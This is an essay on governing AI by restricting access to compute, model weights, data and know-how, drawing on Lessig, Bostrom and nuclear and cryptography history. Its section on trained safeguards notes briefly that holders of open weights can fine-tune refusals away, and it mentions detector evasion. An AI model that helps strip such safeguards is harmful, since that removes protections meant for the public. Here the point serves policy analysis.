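# Restricting access to the knowledge, computing power and tools needed to build harmful AI models

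## Architecture as a way of regulating, and what it takes to build a model

A state, a company or a community of researchers can govern AI by controlling who can obtain what a harmful model requires: research, data, computing power, software, skilled people, or an existing model to start from. Restricting access in this way differs from a legal ban roughly as a speed bump differs from a speed limit. A driver who breaks the speed limit is fined only if the police notice, but speeding over a bump damages the car whether or not anyone is watching.

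In *Code v2* (2006), the revised edition of his 1999 book on regulating the internet, the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig treats the speed bump as an example of architecture, one of four constraints on what people do. Law constrains through the threat of state punishment, norms through community stigma, markets through price, and architecture through physical burdens. Lessig illustrates all four with smoking. The law bans shops from selling cigarettes to minors. Under prevailing norms, a smoker asks the other passengers before lighting up in a car, but doesn't need to ask at a picnic. The market constrains smokers through the price of cigarettes. The design of the cigarette is the architectural constraint, since a strong smell limits where people can smoke it and nicotine treatment makes it harder to give up. A smoker's behavior depends on all four constraints together, and a change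 in one can reinforce or undo another.

Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, uses "architecture" to mean the physical world as people find it, including the parts that somebody made that way. For example, walls limit snooping, and the weight of large objects limits theft. Software sets similar limits on a computer network, where the people who write the code decide for everyone who uses it whether a site asks for a password or a program offers encryption.

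### What sets architecture apart from a rule

Lessig uses examples such as a lock on a neighbour's empty house to show three ways in which architecture differs from law and social norms. First, architecture acts before the deed, as prices do. The law and the neighbours' disapproval punish an intruder only afterwards, if at all, while a lock acts before the intruder gets in. Second, architecture takes effect without anyone enforcing it. A law needs police, prosecutors and courts to have any effect, but a lock needs none of them. Third, architecture binds people who don't know about it. A law that is kept secret deters nobody, but a thief who doesn't realise a door is locked still can't open it.

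People can still defy architecture, as they do when they pick locks or break down doors, but their disobedience takes a different form. In *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Lee Tien, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, imagines a neighbourhood where drug dealers use coin payphones because nobody can trace the calls to their homes. The authorities remove the phones, which takes away an option without imposing a new duty or penalty on the dealers. The dealers can now move to a neighbourhood that still has payphones, which Tien calls exit, or buy disposable mobiles, which Tien calls circumvention. Anyone judging a restriction on AI inputs has to ask how hard each of these is. The example also shows a drawback, because everyone else in the neighbourhood loses the phones too.

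Tien defines architectural regulation as regulation meant to influence acts by "shaping, structuring, or reconfiguring the practical conditions or preconditions of acts". In other words, it shapes conduct through what the built environment or software makes possible, easy or impossible, instead of through threatened punishment. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Code Is Law, Or Is It?*, the law professor Orin Kerr objected to Lessig's slogan "code is law" on the ground that if everything that regulates behaviour is law, then physics, greed and human eyesight are law too. This is a fair objection to the slogan, but it does little to weaken Tien's definition, which covers only constraints that are meant to influence what people do. A speed bump outside a school qualifies because somebody chose to put it there to slow drivers, while gravity does not because nobody chose it for the purpose of constraining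 people.

Three other ways of controlling AI sit close to this one.

A legal ban on building a certain kind of model leaves the means of building it as available as before. It works by influencing the builder's decision, and only if the builder fears being caught.

A licence condition, like a law, forbids misuse without physically preventing it. A developer may publish a model with terms that forbid, say, weapons work, but the file runs identically for a user who has never read them. The developer can only sue after the terms are broken, and must first find the user who broke them.

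A safeguard trained into a model is architecture only for people who don't possess the model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and for an ordinary user the refusal has all three of Lessig's marks: it comes before the harm, it needs no official to enforce it, and it works even if the user doesn't know it exists. Someone who can only send questions to the developer's servers has to get past the safeguard from outside. But the safeguard is stored in the same file as the abilities it guards, so someone who has the file can keep training the model until the refusals disappear. Restrictions on inputs apply earlier, to whether a person can get the file or the means of making one.

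### Law that works through architecture

Governments can often regulate behaviour by using law to change architecture, meaning how things are built. Lessig gives the example of car radio theft. A legislature could raise the penalty to life in prison, which might well stop the thefts but would be barbaric. Alternatively, manufacturers could program each radio to work only in the car it came with, which would make a stolen radio worthless. A government can encourage seatbelt use in at least four ways: it can fine people who don't wear them, pay for campaigns that make not wearing them shameful, subsidise insurers who reward wearing them, or order car makers to fit an ignition that won't start until the belt is fastened. The last option is still a law, but it applies to a handful of manufacturers, and millions of drivers encounter only the ignition.

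The United States has regulated an entire telephone network through its architecture. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act after the FBI complained that newer telephone technology would make wiretapping harder. The Act requires telephone companies to be able to hand over the full content of a target's calls, along with information about who is calling whom. As Tien points out, this largely ruled out encrypted calls that some companies might have sold, and customers can't opt out except by giving up the telephone. According to Lessig, Congress authorised $500 million to alter existing equipment, which one estimate put at about a quarter of the full cost.

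Most restrictions on AI inputs work by threatening suppliers with punishment so that buyers can't get the input. Under a rule against selling advanced chips to certain buyers, the seller risks prosecution, and the buyer, who may live beyond the reach of that country's courts, can't buy the chips. A large part of the appeal is that a state can constrain people it has no power to punish, provided it has power over their suppliers.

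Regulating through architecture is less open than regulating through ordinary rules. Lessig recounts that after the US Supreme Court struck down racial covenants in property deeds in 1948, local communities turned to highways without easy crossings, railway lines and zoning. The covenants had at least stated their purpose, but the segregation that followed looked like the sum of private choices. Tien goes further, arguing that enforcing an ordinary rule means accusing someone in public, which gives people an occasion to argue that the rule is a bad one. A visitor who can't find a payphone is merely annoyed, and doesn't know there was a decision to argue with. Tien also reports the opposite view, from the legal scholar Neal Katyal, who thinks the worry is overstated and wants governments to use architecture more. Katyal observes that conventional policing already relies on informants, undercover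 officers and other methods the public never sees. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on the measure. People can read a published regulation restricting chip sales and contest it in court, but they have no such text to contest when a laboratory quietly decides not to publish a method.

### Is software really architecture?

A more technical criticism of Lessig's scheme bears on how far anyone should trust a digital lock. In *Regulation by Software*, James Grimmelmann (2005) argues that software should be treated as a fifth constraint, separate from architecture. He grants that both are automated, in that they run without further human decisions, and immediate, in that they prevent an act instead of punishing it. But software is also plastic in a way that physical structures are not. A programmer can write almost any rule that she can state precisely and apply it to billions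 of cases at almost no extra cost. She could, for example, program a vending machine to refuse customers who have ever kicked another vending machine.

The same plasticity makes software fragile. A hacker can make a program work against its own purpose, and changing a single bit can make a program that worked perfectly fail completely. Grimmelmann notes that nobody could disable a highway so easily.

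A defender of Lessig can reply that he groups constraints by how they operate on a person, and that architecture takes effect by itself, without anyone having to impose it each time. Grimmelmann concedes that software does exactly this, so by that test its plasticity is a difference within the category. The label matters little for classification, but software's fragility still matters. A software restriction, such as a login or a filter on requests, can be precise enough to allow one question and refuse the next, but it can also fail suddenly and for everyone. Withholding a physical object is cruder, since a chip that is never delivered is unavailable for cancer research as well as weapons design, but nobody can get around the lack of a chip by typing a cleverly worded request.

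### How a developer builds a model

Knowing how a model's inputs are used makes it easier to see which ones anyone could withhold. The steps below describe how a language model is built. Image and biology models differ in detail but follow the same outline.

The developer first chooses a design, which amounts to a very long chain of simple arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). The weights start out random. The developer then gathers data, often trillions of words, and cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. During training, the software feeds in a passage, the model guesses the next token, and the software measures how wrong the guess was. It then works out what small change to each weight would have improved the guess, and makes those changes. This repeats until the developer runs out of data or money, or decides to stop. The result is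 a file of weights that produces good guesses. In the process, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much else that helps it guess.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of chosen data to change what the model does. Developers use it to turn a text-predictor into an assistant that answers some questions and declines others. The same procedure with different data will make the model less likely to decline.

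Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, written in FLOP. For language models of the usual design a rule of thumb gives it closely enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens)

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, two to guess the token and about four to work out the corrections. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is modest by current standards, therefore needs about 6 × 10^23 operations (FLOP). A data-centre chip of the generation sold in 2023 might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so one chip would take about 47 years and a thousand chips about 17 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy a hundred thousand such chips for about a month.

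Once trained, the model's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. Fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, some 140,000 times less than the original training. One chip could do that much arithmetic in about three hours, though in practice the work would be split across several chips to provide enough memory.

### Which inputs a holder can keep from others

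The inputs differ in ways that determine whether restricting them can work at all. The table compares them on three points: whether copying is free or nearly free, whether one holder can exclude others, and whether that holder can revoke access.

| Input | Free to copy? | Can one holder shut others out? | Can the holder take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge (papers, methods) | Yes | Only until someone else publishes or rediscovers it | No |
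| Skilled people and their tacit knowledge | No; learning takes years of practice | In part, through employment and visas | In part; the person leaves with the skill |
| Data | Yes | Only if the collection is private | Not from anyone with a copy |
| Chips a builder owns | No | Yes, if there are few makers | Not the chips; future sales and support, yes |
| Computing power a builder rents | No | Yes | Yes, almost at once |
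| Training software | Yes | Only if the source is closed, and much of it is open | Not existing copies; updates, yes |
| Weights of an existing model | Yes | Yes, while they stay secret | Not after release or theft |

Tacit knowledge, in the second row, is skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey, such as knowing why a training run has begun to go wrong.

Computing power is the only input in the table that is physical, that a builder uses up hour by hour, and that a supplier can cut off mid-project. Skilled people are also hard to copy, but they can resign. The other inputs are information, which tends to become uncontrollable once it leaks.

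An existing model, the last row of the table, can replace most of the rows above it, because its weights already contain the results of the computing power, the data and much of the skill used to make it. Someone who obtains the weights can skip the 17 days on a thousand chips and start with the three hours. Restrictions on chips or data therefore protect against a given level of ability only until someone releases or loses a model at that level. This applies to people who have the weights, not to those who only use the model through someone else's service.

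Physical barriers can only partly control access to inputs that are information. The rest depends on an arrangement among the people who hold them. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner calls such an arrangement a knowledge-control regime. It settles, by law or informal practice, who may obtain, use and pass on a piece of knowledge. Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, applies the idea to AI and mentions the example of confidentiality between therapist and patient. The therapist may hear the patient's secrets and use them in treatment but has a duty not to repeat them, while the patient remains free to tell anyone. A regime can also exist to spread knowledge, as a Creative Commons licence does.

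AI research already has a regime that helps spread its results. Shevlane explains that under conference rules, nobody owns the ideas in a published paper, and its authors can ask for a citation but can't stop anyone from using the work. Researchers also expect one another to put their code online so that others can check the result. But in AI the fullest description of a result is often the trained model itself, so sharing the evidence for a paper can mean giving out a working copy of the system.

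## The argument that restricting inputs prevents harm

The argument for restricting an input has four premises:

1. There are harmful systems that nobody can build without that input.
2. Few people or organisations hold the input, and they are able to withhold it.
3. Would-be misusers will not soon get the input, or something that does the same job, in another way.
4. The delay is worth more than the research, defence and ordinary use that the restriction costs.

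If premise 1, 2 or 3 is false, the restriction doesn't stop the people it was meant to stop. If only premise 4 is false, it stops them but isn't worth having. The argument can hold for one harm and fail for another, so someone can consistently favour withholding a model that helps people make viruses while opposing limits on one that writes fake product reviews.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sets out a common version of the argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research. At some point this could help people hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, and enough people would try. Society isn't ready to stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions, so the only answer is to keep capable models from spreading. Toner accepts every step except the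 conclusion. She thinks such restrictions would fail after a few years and greatly reduce freedom in the meantime.

### Inputs that a harmful system can't do without

Premise 1 is hardest to assess when the input is knowledge, because people differ in how much they need to be told. *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using fission to make a bomb, or a demonstration that somebody has done it. An attention hazard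 arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea already in the open literature, which saves an adversary the search. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a firm's way of organising its work.

A laboratory that withholds a model's weights guards only against the data hazard. If it announces what the model can do, it still spreads the idea, which may be all a strong team elsewhere needs to build a similar model.

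Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect. An enemy hazard is the risk that information makes an adversary stronger. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field creates dangerous capabilities, regardless of who the current rivals are. The argument for restricting inputs works best against enemy hazards, where some holders of the inputs are safe and others aren't. It works less well if the main danger is a model escaping its own developer's control, because the few remaining holders can then cause the disaster themselves. For this reason, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, including in their own countries, rather than leave it to a small club of approved developers. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards human extinction as the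 likely result of the current course.

An input that is necessary today may not be necessary for long. Toner distinguishes two targets a policy might have: the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, and a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. Training frontier models takes more and more computing power, but the cost of reaching a fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She says it often takes only a couple of years before something that needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

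Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, make a similar comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get around, but in their view AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck and its core techniques are well known. This seems too strong for frontier models, since chips are physical and developing the largest models takes a great many of them. Toner herself thinks chip controls are a much more realistic way to limit who can build world-class clusters than to stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. But the kinds of misuse that worry most people depend on reaching a fixed level of capability, and there Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger.

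Someone who wants to misuse a model may need other things besides the model. A person planning a biological attack has to buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and have practical laboratory skill. Restricting models prevents the attack only if the attacker could meet all these requirements and lacked only the help a model would give.

If somebody built an equally harmful model without the input, or with an amount of it too small to control, that would be evidence against premise 1. So would a demonstration that attackers do as well without a model as with one, because the harm would then not depend on the model.

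### One holder is enough to release it

Premise 2 includes the word "few" because a secret shared by many holders is only as safe as the least cautious of them. If each of n holders independently releases the input with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, the chance of a release is 14% for three holders and 40% for ten.

This can happen even if no holder is reckless. The model in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) assumes that every holder wants only the common good and estimates the value of acting with some random error. When the true value is negative, most holders will refrain, but the one with the most favourable error may not. Since any holder can act alone, whether anyone acts depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be more optimistic when there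 are more holders. This is the unilateralist's curse. In the paper's main example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder then acts mistakenly about 16% of the time, and with four holders the chance that at least one does is about half.

One historical case is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide a touch of home. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

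The formula assumes that holders decide independently. If they don't, the chance of a release may be lower or higher than the formula gives. Ten laboratories that read the same test results, obey the same law and consult the same experts will tend to make the same decision. If they always did, the chance of a release would stay at 5% however many of them there were. But a holder may also release because the others haven't, for example to win customers as the only open supplier. If no two of the ten would ever release the same thing, the chance of a release would rise to 50%. Each holder's chance of releasing may also rise, because a holder who expects a rival to publish soon has less reason to wait. If it rose from 5% to 10% for every holder, the formula would give a 65% chance of a release from ten holders.

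Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to set a higher threshold for acting. In a version of their model where a lone decision-maker should act on any estimate above zero, each of two holders should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for one above 1. Another way is for those able to act to vote and abide by the result. Even letting the tallest holder decide for everyone would work surprisingly well in the model, because the tallest person is no more likely to be an optimist than anyone else. Holders can keep their own opinions throughout, in line with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

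Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument for the curse but thinks existing institutions often deal with it already. For example, a researcher whose software flags a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of drug development exist to catch such problems. He thinks the curse matters most where no such safeguards exist: with rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas, and with new technologies. He places future AI in all three groups.

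A more basic objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with security clearance presumably thought it wrong. They admit that it isn't clear their principle would have improved history, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, bases its argument on that admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that scholars in the past may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did good. This is a serious objection to a general rule of conformity, but it doesn't save premise 2, because more holders make a release more likely whether or not the release is good.

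The curse is reversed when each of several parties can block a project. The most pessimistic of them then decides, so too many good projects fail. A builder who needs chips from one company, a data centre from another and a licence from a government can be stopped by any of the three. Suppliers therefore tend to err towards refusal when a builder needs all of their inputs, and towards release when any one of them can provide the same input.

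Premise 2 fails if someone outside the arrangement has the input, or if a holder can't keep it secure. Theft doesn't require a holder's consent, so the risk of theft is in addition to the risks the formula counts.

### How long the restriction lasts

Restricting an input mainly affects people who could use it but could not produce it themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for actors skilled enough to apply a piece of research but not to discover it. A restriction has little effect on people who could produce the input, and none on people who could never use it.

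Which misusers benefit depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps strong teams that couldn't quite have reached it alone. Code helps weaker teams more, because a strong team can rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model. A restriction therefore delays some misusers longer than others, and a single figure for the delay can mislead. Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries, especially states, can match the frontier within months. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a state may employ researchers who could do the work independently, but they warn against judging a restriction by the most capable wrongdoers alone, since many others have less talent and less computing power. Both points can be true, because a rule that delays a hostile government by three months may delay a small criminal group by two years.

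A clumsy restriction can shorten the delay. An adversary who discovers that somebody is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and work harder on it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He also suggests that secrets may leak faster as the gap between leader and follower grows. If so, a country that speeds up its own research may mainly speed up its rivals' research, while its lead stays about the same.

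Researchers often justify publishing by saying that somebody else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this excuse aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. That is good advice for people drafting a shared rule, because a field in which everyone uses the excuse can't restrain anything. It is weaker advice for a single laboratory in a field with no such rule. If nine other laboratories really are about to publish, a tenth that holds back gives up its own publication and causes almost no delay. The same difficulty arises between countries. Barnett and Scher expect that a halt in the United States alone would not last, because other nations would eventually catch up, and they value it mainly for the time it would give diplomats to negotiate a wider one.

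To refute premise 3, a critic would have to show that the people the restriction targets built, bought or stole an equivalent before anyone used the delay. A reproduction by a leading university laboratory is weaker evidence than it looks unless the laboratory publishes the result, because would-be misusers may be far less capable.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Premise 4 is hard to settle because the same paper or model often helps both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine whether a piece of research helps attackers or defenders more, starting with two that determine how much attackers gain.

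- Counterfactual possession: would attackers get the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or from one another? If so, publishing adds little to the danger.
- Capacity to absorb and apply it: will attackers read and understand the work, does it contain everything they need, and can they convert defensive knowledge to offensive use? The design of a detector, for instance, can show an attacker what to avoid.

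Both factors also apply to defenders. A warning does little to help people who already knew of the threat or can't act on it. Three other factors affect only defenders.

- Resources for finding a solution: how many more people will work on a defence because of the publication?
- Availability of a solution: is there an effective defence at all, or is the weakness built into the way the system works?
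- Cost of spreading the solution: can one company fix the problem centrally, or must millions of people change what they do?

Nearly all of these factors favor publishing software vulnerabilities. Somebody else will probably find the flaw anyway. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Publishing a flaw after warning the software's maker therefore tends to help defenders. AI researchers borrowed this reasoning, and OpenAI described its gradual release of GPT-2, a text-generating model from 2019, as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

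In other fields, published knowledge can help attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks by hand. For some viruses, nobody has managed to make a vaccine. The imbalance is extreme for nuclear weapons, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

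Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is closer to these cases than to a software bug, because it exploits ordinary social life. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software patch can fix. Telling the public to be more suspicious also does harm if people then stop believing true things.

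Software can sometimes detect fakes, but an attacker can train a system to evade the detector. Grover's developers, whose model writes fake news articles, used their detector to filter out the articles it could catch. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the developers trained the detector on many such examples. Detecting cloned voices might also require monitoring private telephone calls, and the detector would flag some genuine ones. Publishing a discovery may also help defenders less than expected, because they are often large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves.

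One paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. It leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the damage.

Their argument depends on the target being social, but some of the most pressing worries today concern AI that attacks software, where the older lesson may apply. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, that anyone can download them, and that defenders came to rely on them. Yet they concede that early internet attacks completely upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. A patch doesn't protect a hospital until it is installed there, so the difficulty of distributing fixes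 can favour attackers even in software.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how a delay can help or backfire. Suppose that misuse of some model causes harm at a steady rate r per month until a defence arrives D months from now. A restriction delays misuse by T months, but it may also delay the defence by E months, for instance because fewer researchers can study the model. Misuse then starts at T and stops at D + E, so the total harm is

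r × max(0, D + E − T)

The "max" only prevents the harm from going below zero when the defence arrives before the misuse can start.

Suppose D is 24 months and T is 6 months; both numbers are invented. Without the restriction, the total harm is 24r. If the restriction doesn't slow the defence at all, the harm falls by a quarter, to 18r. If it slows the defence by 8 months, the harm rises to 26r, about 8% more than without the restriction. The restriction leaves the total harm unchanged when E equals T.

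The formula counts only misuse, while premise 4 also includes the research and ordinary use that people lose. If these are worth c per month and the restriction lasts T months, the restriction does more good than harm only when r × (T − E) is greater than c × T, provided the defence doesn't arrive before misuse starts. If T is six months and the defence arrives two months late, the monthly harm would have to be more than one and a half times the monthly benefit. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) stresses that limits on the spread of AI impede beneficial uses along with harmful ones, and adds that such limits become less practical as the number of developers grows.

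The example leaves out a good deal:

- Harm is rarely steady. It may grow as more people learn a technique, or arrive as a single catastrophe.
- T differs between misusers, and some of them will switch to another model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes this kind of substitution in its model of open release, along with how many defenders have access and whether they put a defence into use.
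- A defence seldom stops all misuse on one day.
- Whoever controls the restricted input gains power over everyone else. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's warning that people with access to secrets have a personal interest in keeping them secret.

E can also be negative if the holders give the input to defenders first. Toner's own proposal relies on a similar idea. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". She supports modest delays as long as people use the time, for example to help infrastructure companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. A government that uses those months only to police access benefits much less from the delay.

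A laboratory may also choose how long to delay a release based on its own interests. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a period in which defenders can use a new model before its general release. It finds that the best period for society can be longer than the one the laboratory chooses, because the laboratory bears the cost of waiting while other people receive much of the protection. This result comes from a simplified game with a single release, in which defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got.

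The deepest disagreement is over D. Kapoor and Narayanan expect investment in defence to work, as it largely did for software. They think one discovery that makes training cheaper could undo a restriction that relies on a single chokepoint, while society is still unprepared. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defence because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against. If no defence ever arrives, a six-month restriction delays the harm by six months, after which it continues indefinitely. Anyone who expects that outcome needs a restriction that lasts indefinitely, and has to explain how it would keep working as the same model becomes cheaper to build.

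## Earlier attempts to restrict technical knowledge

Governments and scientists have tried to keep technical knowledge from spreading in nuclear physics, cryptography, virology and computer security. Some restrictions lasted a few weeks, and others are still in force after eighty years. The longest-lasting ones controlled materials as well as knowledge.

### Nuclear physics

The first attempt relied entirely on persuasion. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom struck by one neutron might release two, which would strike two more atoms, and so on. He assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom at the end of 1938, Szilard asked physicists in America and France not to publish measurements of the neutrons released. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's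 team in Paris refused and published in the spring of 1939, and that team's publication alone was enough to end the attempt.

A second attempt, in 1940, went better. American journals agreed to send papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, which could ask for publication to be delayed. Authors kept their claim to priority because the journals recorded when each manuscript arrived. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their report on plutonium in January 1941, and *Physical Review* printed it in 1946. But withholding papers can also reveal information, as it did in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

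By then the US Army was taking over the research through the Manhattan Project. Unlike Szilard, the Army could employ the scientists, censor their mail and tell each of them only what their job required. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy.

Congress made the secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material they need, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Information can be restricted without an official classifying it, so a physicist who works out a weapon design alone at home already holds restricted data. Lawyers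 therefore call such information "born secret". The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), traces this system from Szilard's appeals onwards. He shows that officials also used publication to protect secrets. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, they released an account of the general science, partly to define what everyone else had to keep secret.

In 1979 the government tried to apply the Act to the press. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. The government replied that public facts could become dangerous when combined. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued an injunction against publication, the first of its kind as far as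 he knew.

Warren doubted that the article would work as a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes heavy industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in its research. His example was the French physicists of the late 1930s, who did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing others, an oversight that no nuclear physicist spotted for about a year. He then weighed the damage to press freedom if he wrongly silenced the magazine against the risk of contributing to a nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish. This reasoning is flawed because it favours censorship whenever the alleged catastrophe is large enough, however small the article's contribution to it.

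The magazine later asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the injunction, arguing that the three key concepts were in the public domain. The injunction stayed in place, but other newspapers soon published the information. The government then dropped the case and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. The injunction had lasted about six months, and no higher court ruled on whether information can be born secret.

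### Guarding the material after the physics was known

By the 1960s, the basic physics was no longer much of a barrier to designing a nuclear bomb. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began hiring physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years, they had a design that the laboratory's experts considered workable.

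Building a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium or plutonium as well as a design. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90%. The two main isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than 1%, so separating them takes a large and expensive plant. Plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from the radioactive fuel. Inspectors can visit these facilities, weigh the material that goes in and comes out, and investigate any shortfall, such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for a bomb. They can't detect a copied blueprint this way, because the original is still there.

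These controls can fail. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to several governments, including Libya's. Libya also obtained plans for a warhead, but it never produced the material to build one and gave up its programme in 2003.

### Tacit knowledge

Libya also lacked people who knew how to build a bomb. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers about this kind of skill for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers used equations and very large computer programs, but the programs only approximated an explosion, so designers still had to judge whether a small change to a tested design would matter, or whether to believe a surprising result. New designers took years to learn this, mostly by working beside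 experienced ones and comparing their predictions with actual tests.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how the bomb spread. Britain didn't test one until 1952, even though its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, which suggests that written information wasn't enough to copy the weapon quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers retired without successors, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense be "uninvented". A later government would have to reinvent them rather than rely on written plans.

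The best reply is that people who never met the original experts can rebuild tacit knowledge. China and South Africa developed bombs without training at Los Alamos. They could also settle for cruder weapons than the American designers in MacKenzie and Spinardi's study worked on. The Hiroshima bomb was simple enough that the United States used it without a full test. The American designers' skill may have been essential for a compact modern warhead but much less important for a weapon that could destroy a city.

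This reply seems right about permanence, but losing tacit knowledge can still delay work by years. In the 2000s the United States found that it could no longer make a material code-named Fogbank, which it needed to refurbish an old warhead. Even with records and a new plant, its engineers took years to recover the process. They eventually learned that the original recipe had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important.

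### Cryptography

Anyone with a computer and the right program can encrypt a message, and the program costs nothing to copy. Encryption requires no scarce material that governments could control, as they do enriched uranium. When academics began publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s, the US government tried to slow their spread through export controls so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. It classed encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department or, from December 1996, the Commerce Department.

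As a doctoral student at Berkeley, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, which filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the program, a paper explaining it, or a set of instructions in English, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued. Under later Commerce Department rules, putting an encryption program online counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from accessing it. The rules exempted code printed in a book but not the same code on a floppy disk. Supporters of the encryption program PGP therefore printed its source code as a book, which volunteers abroad scanned and turned back into software.

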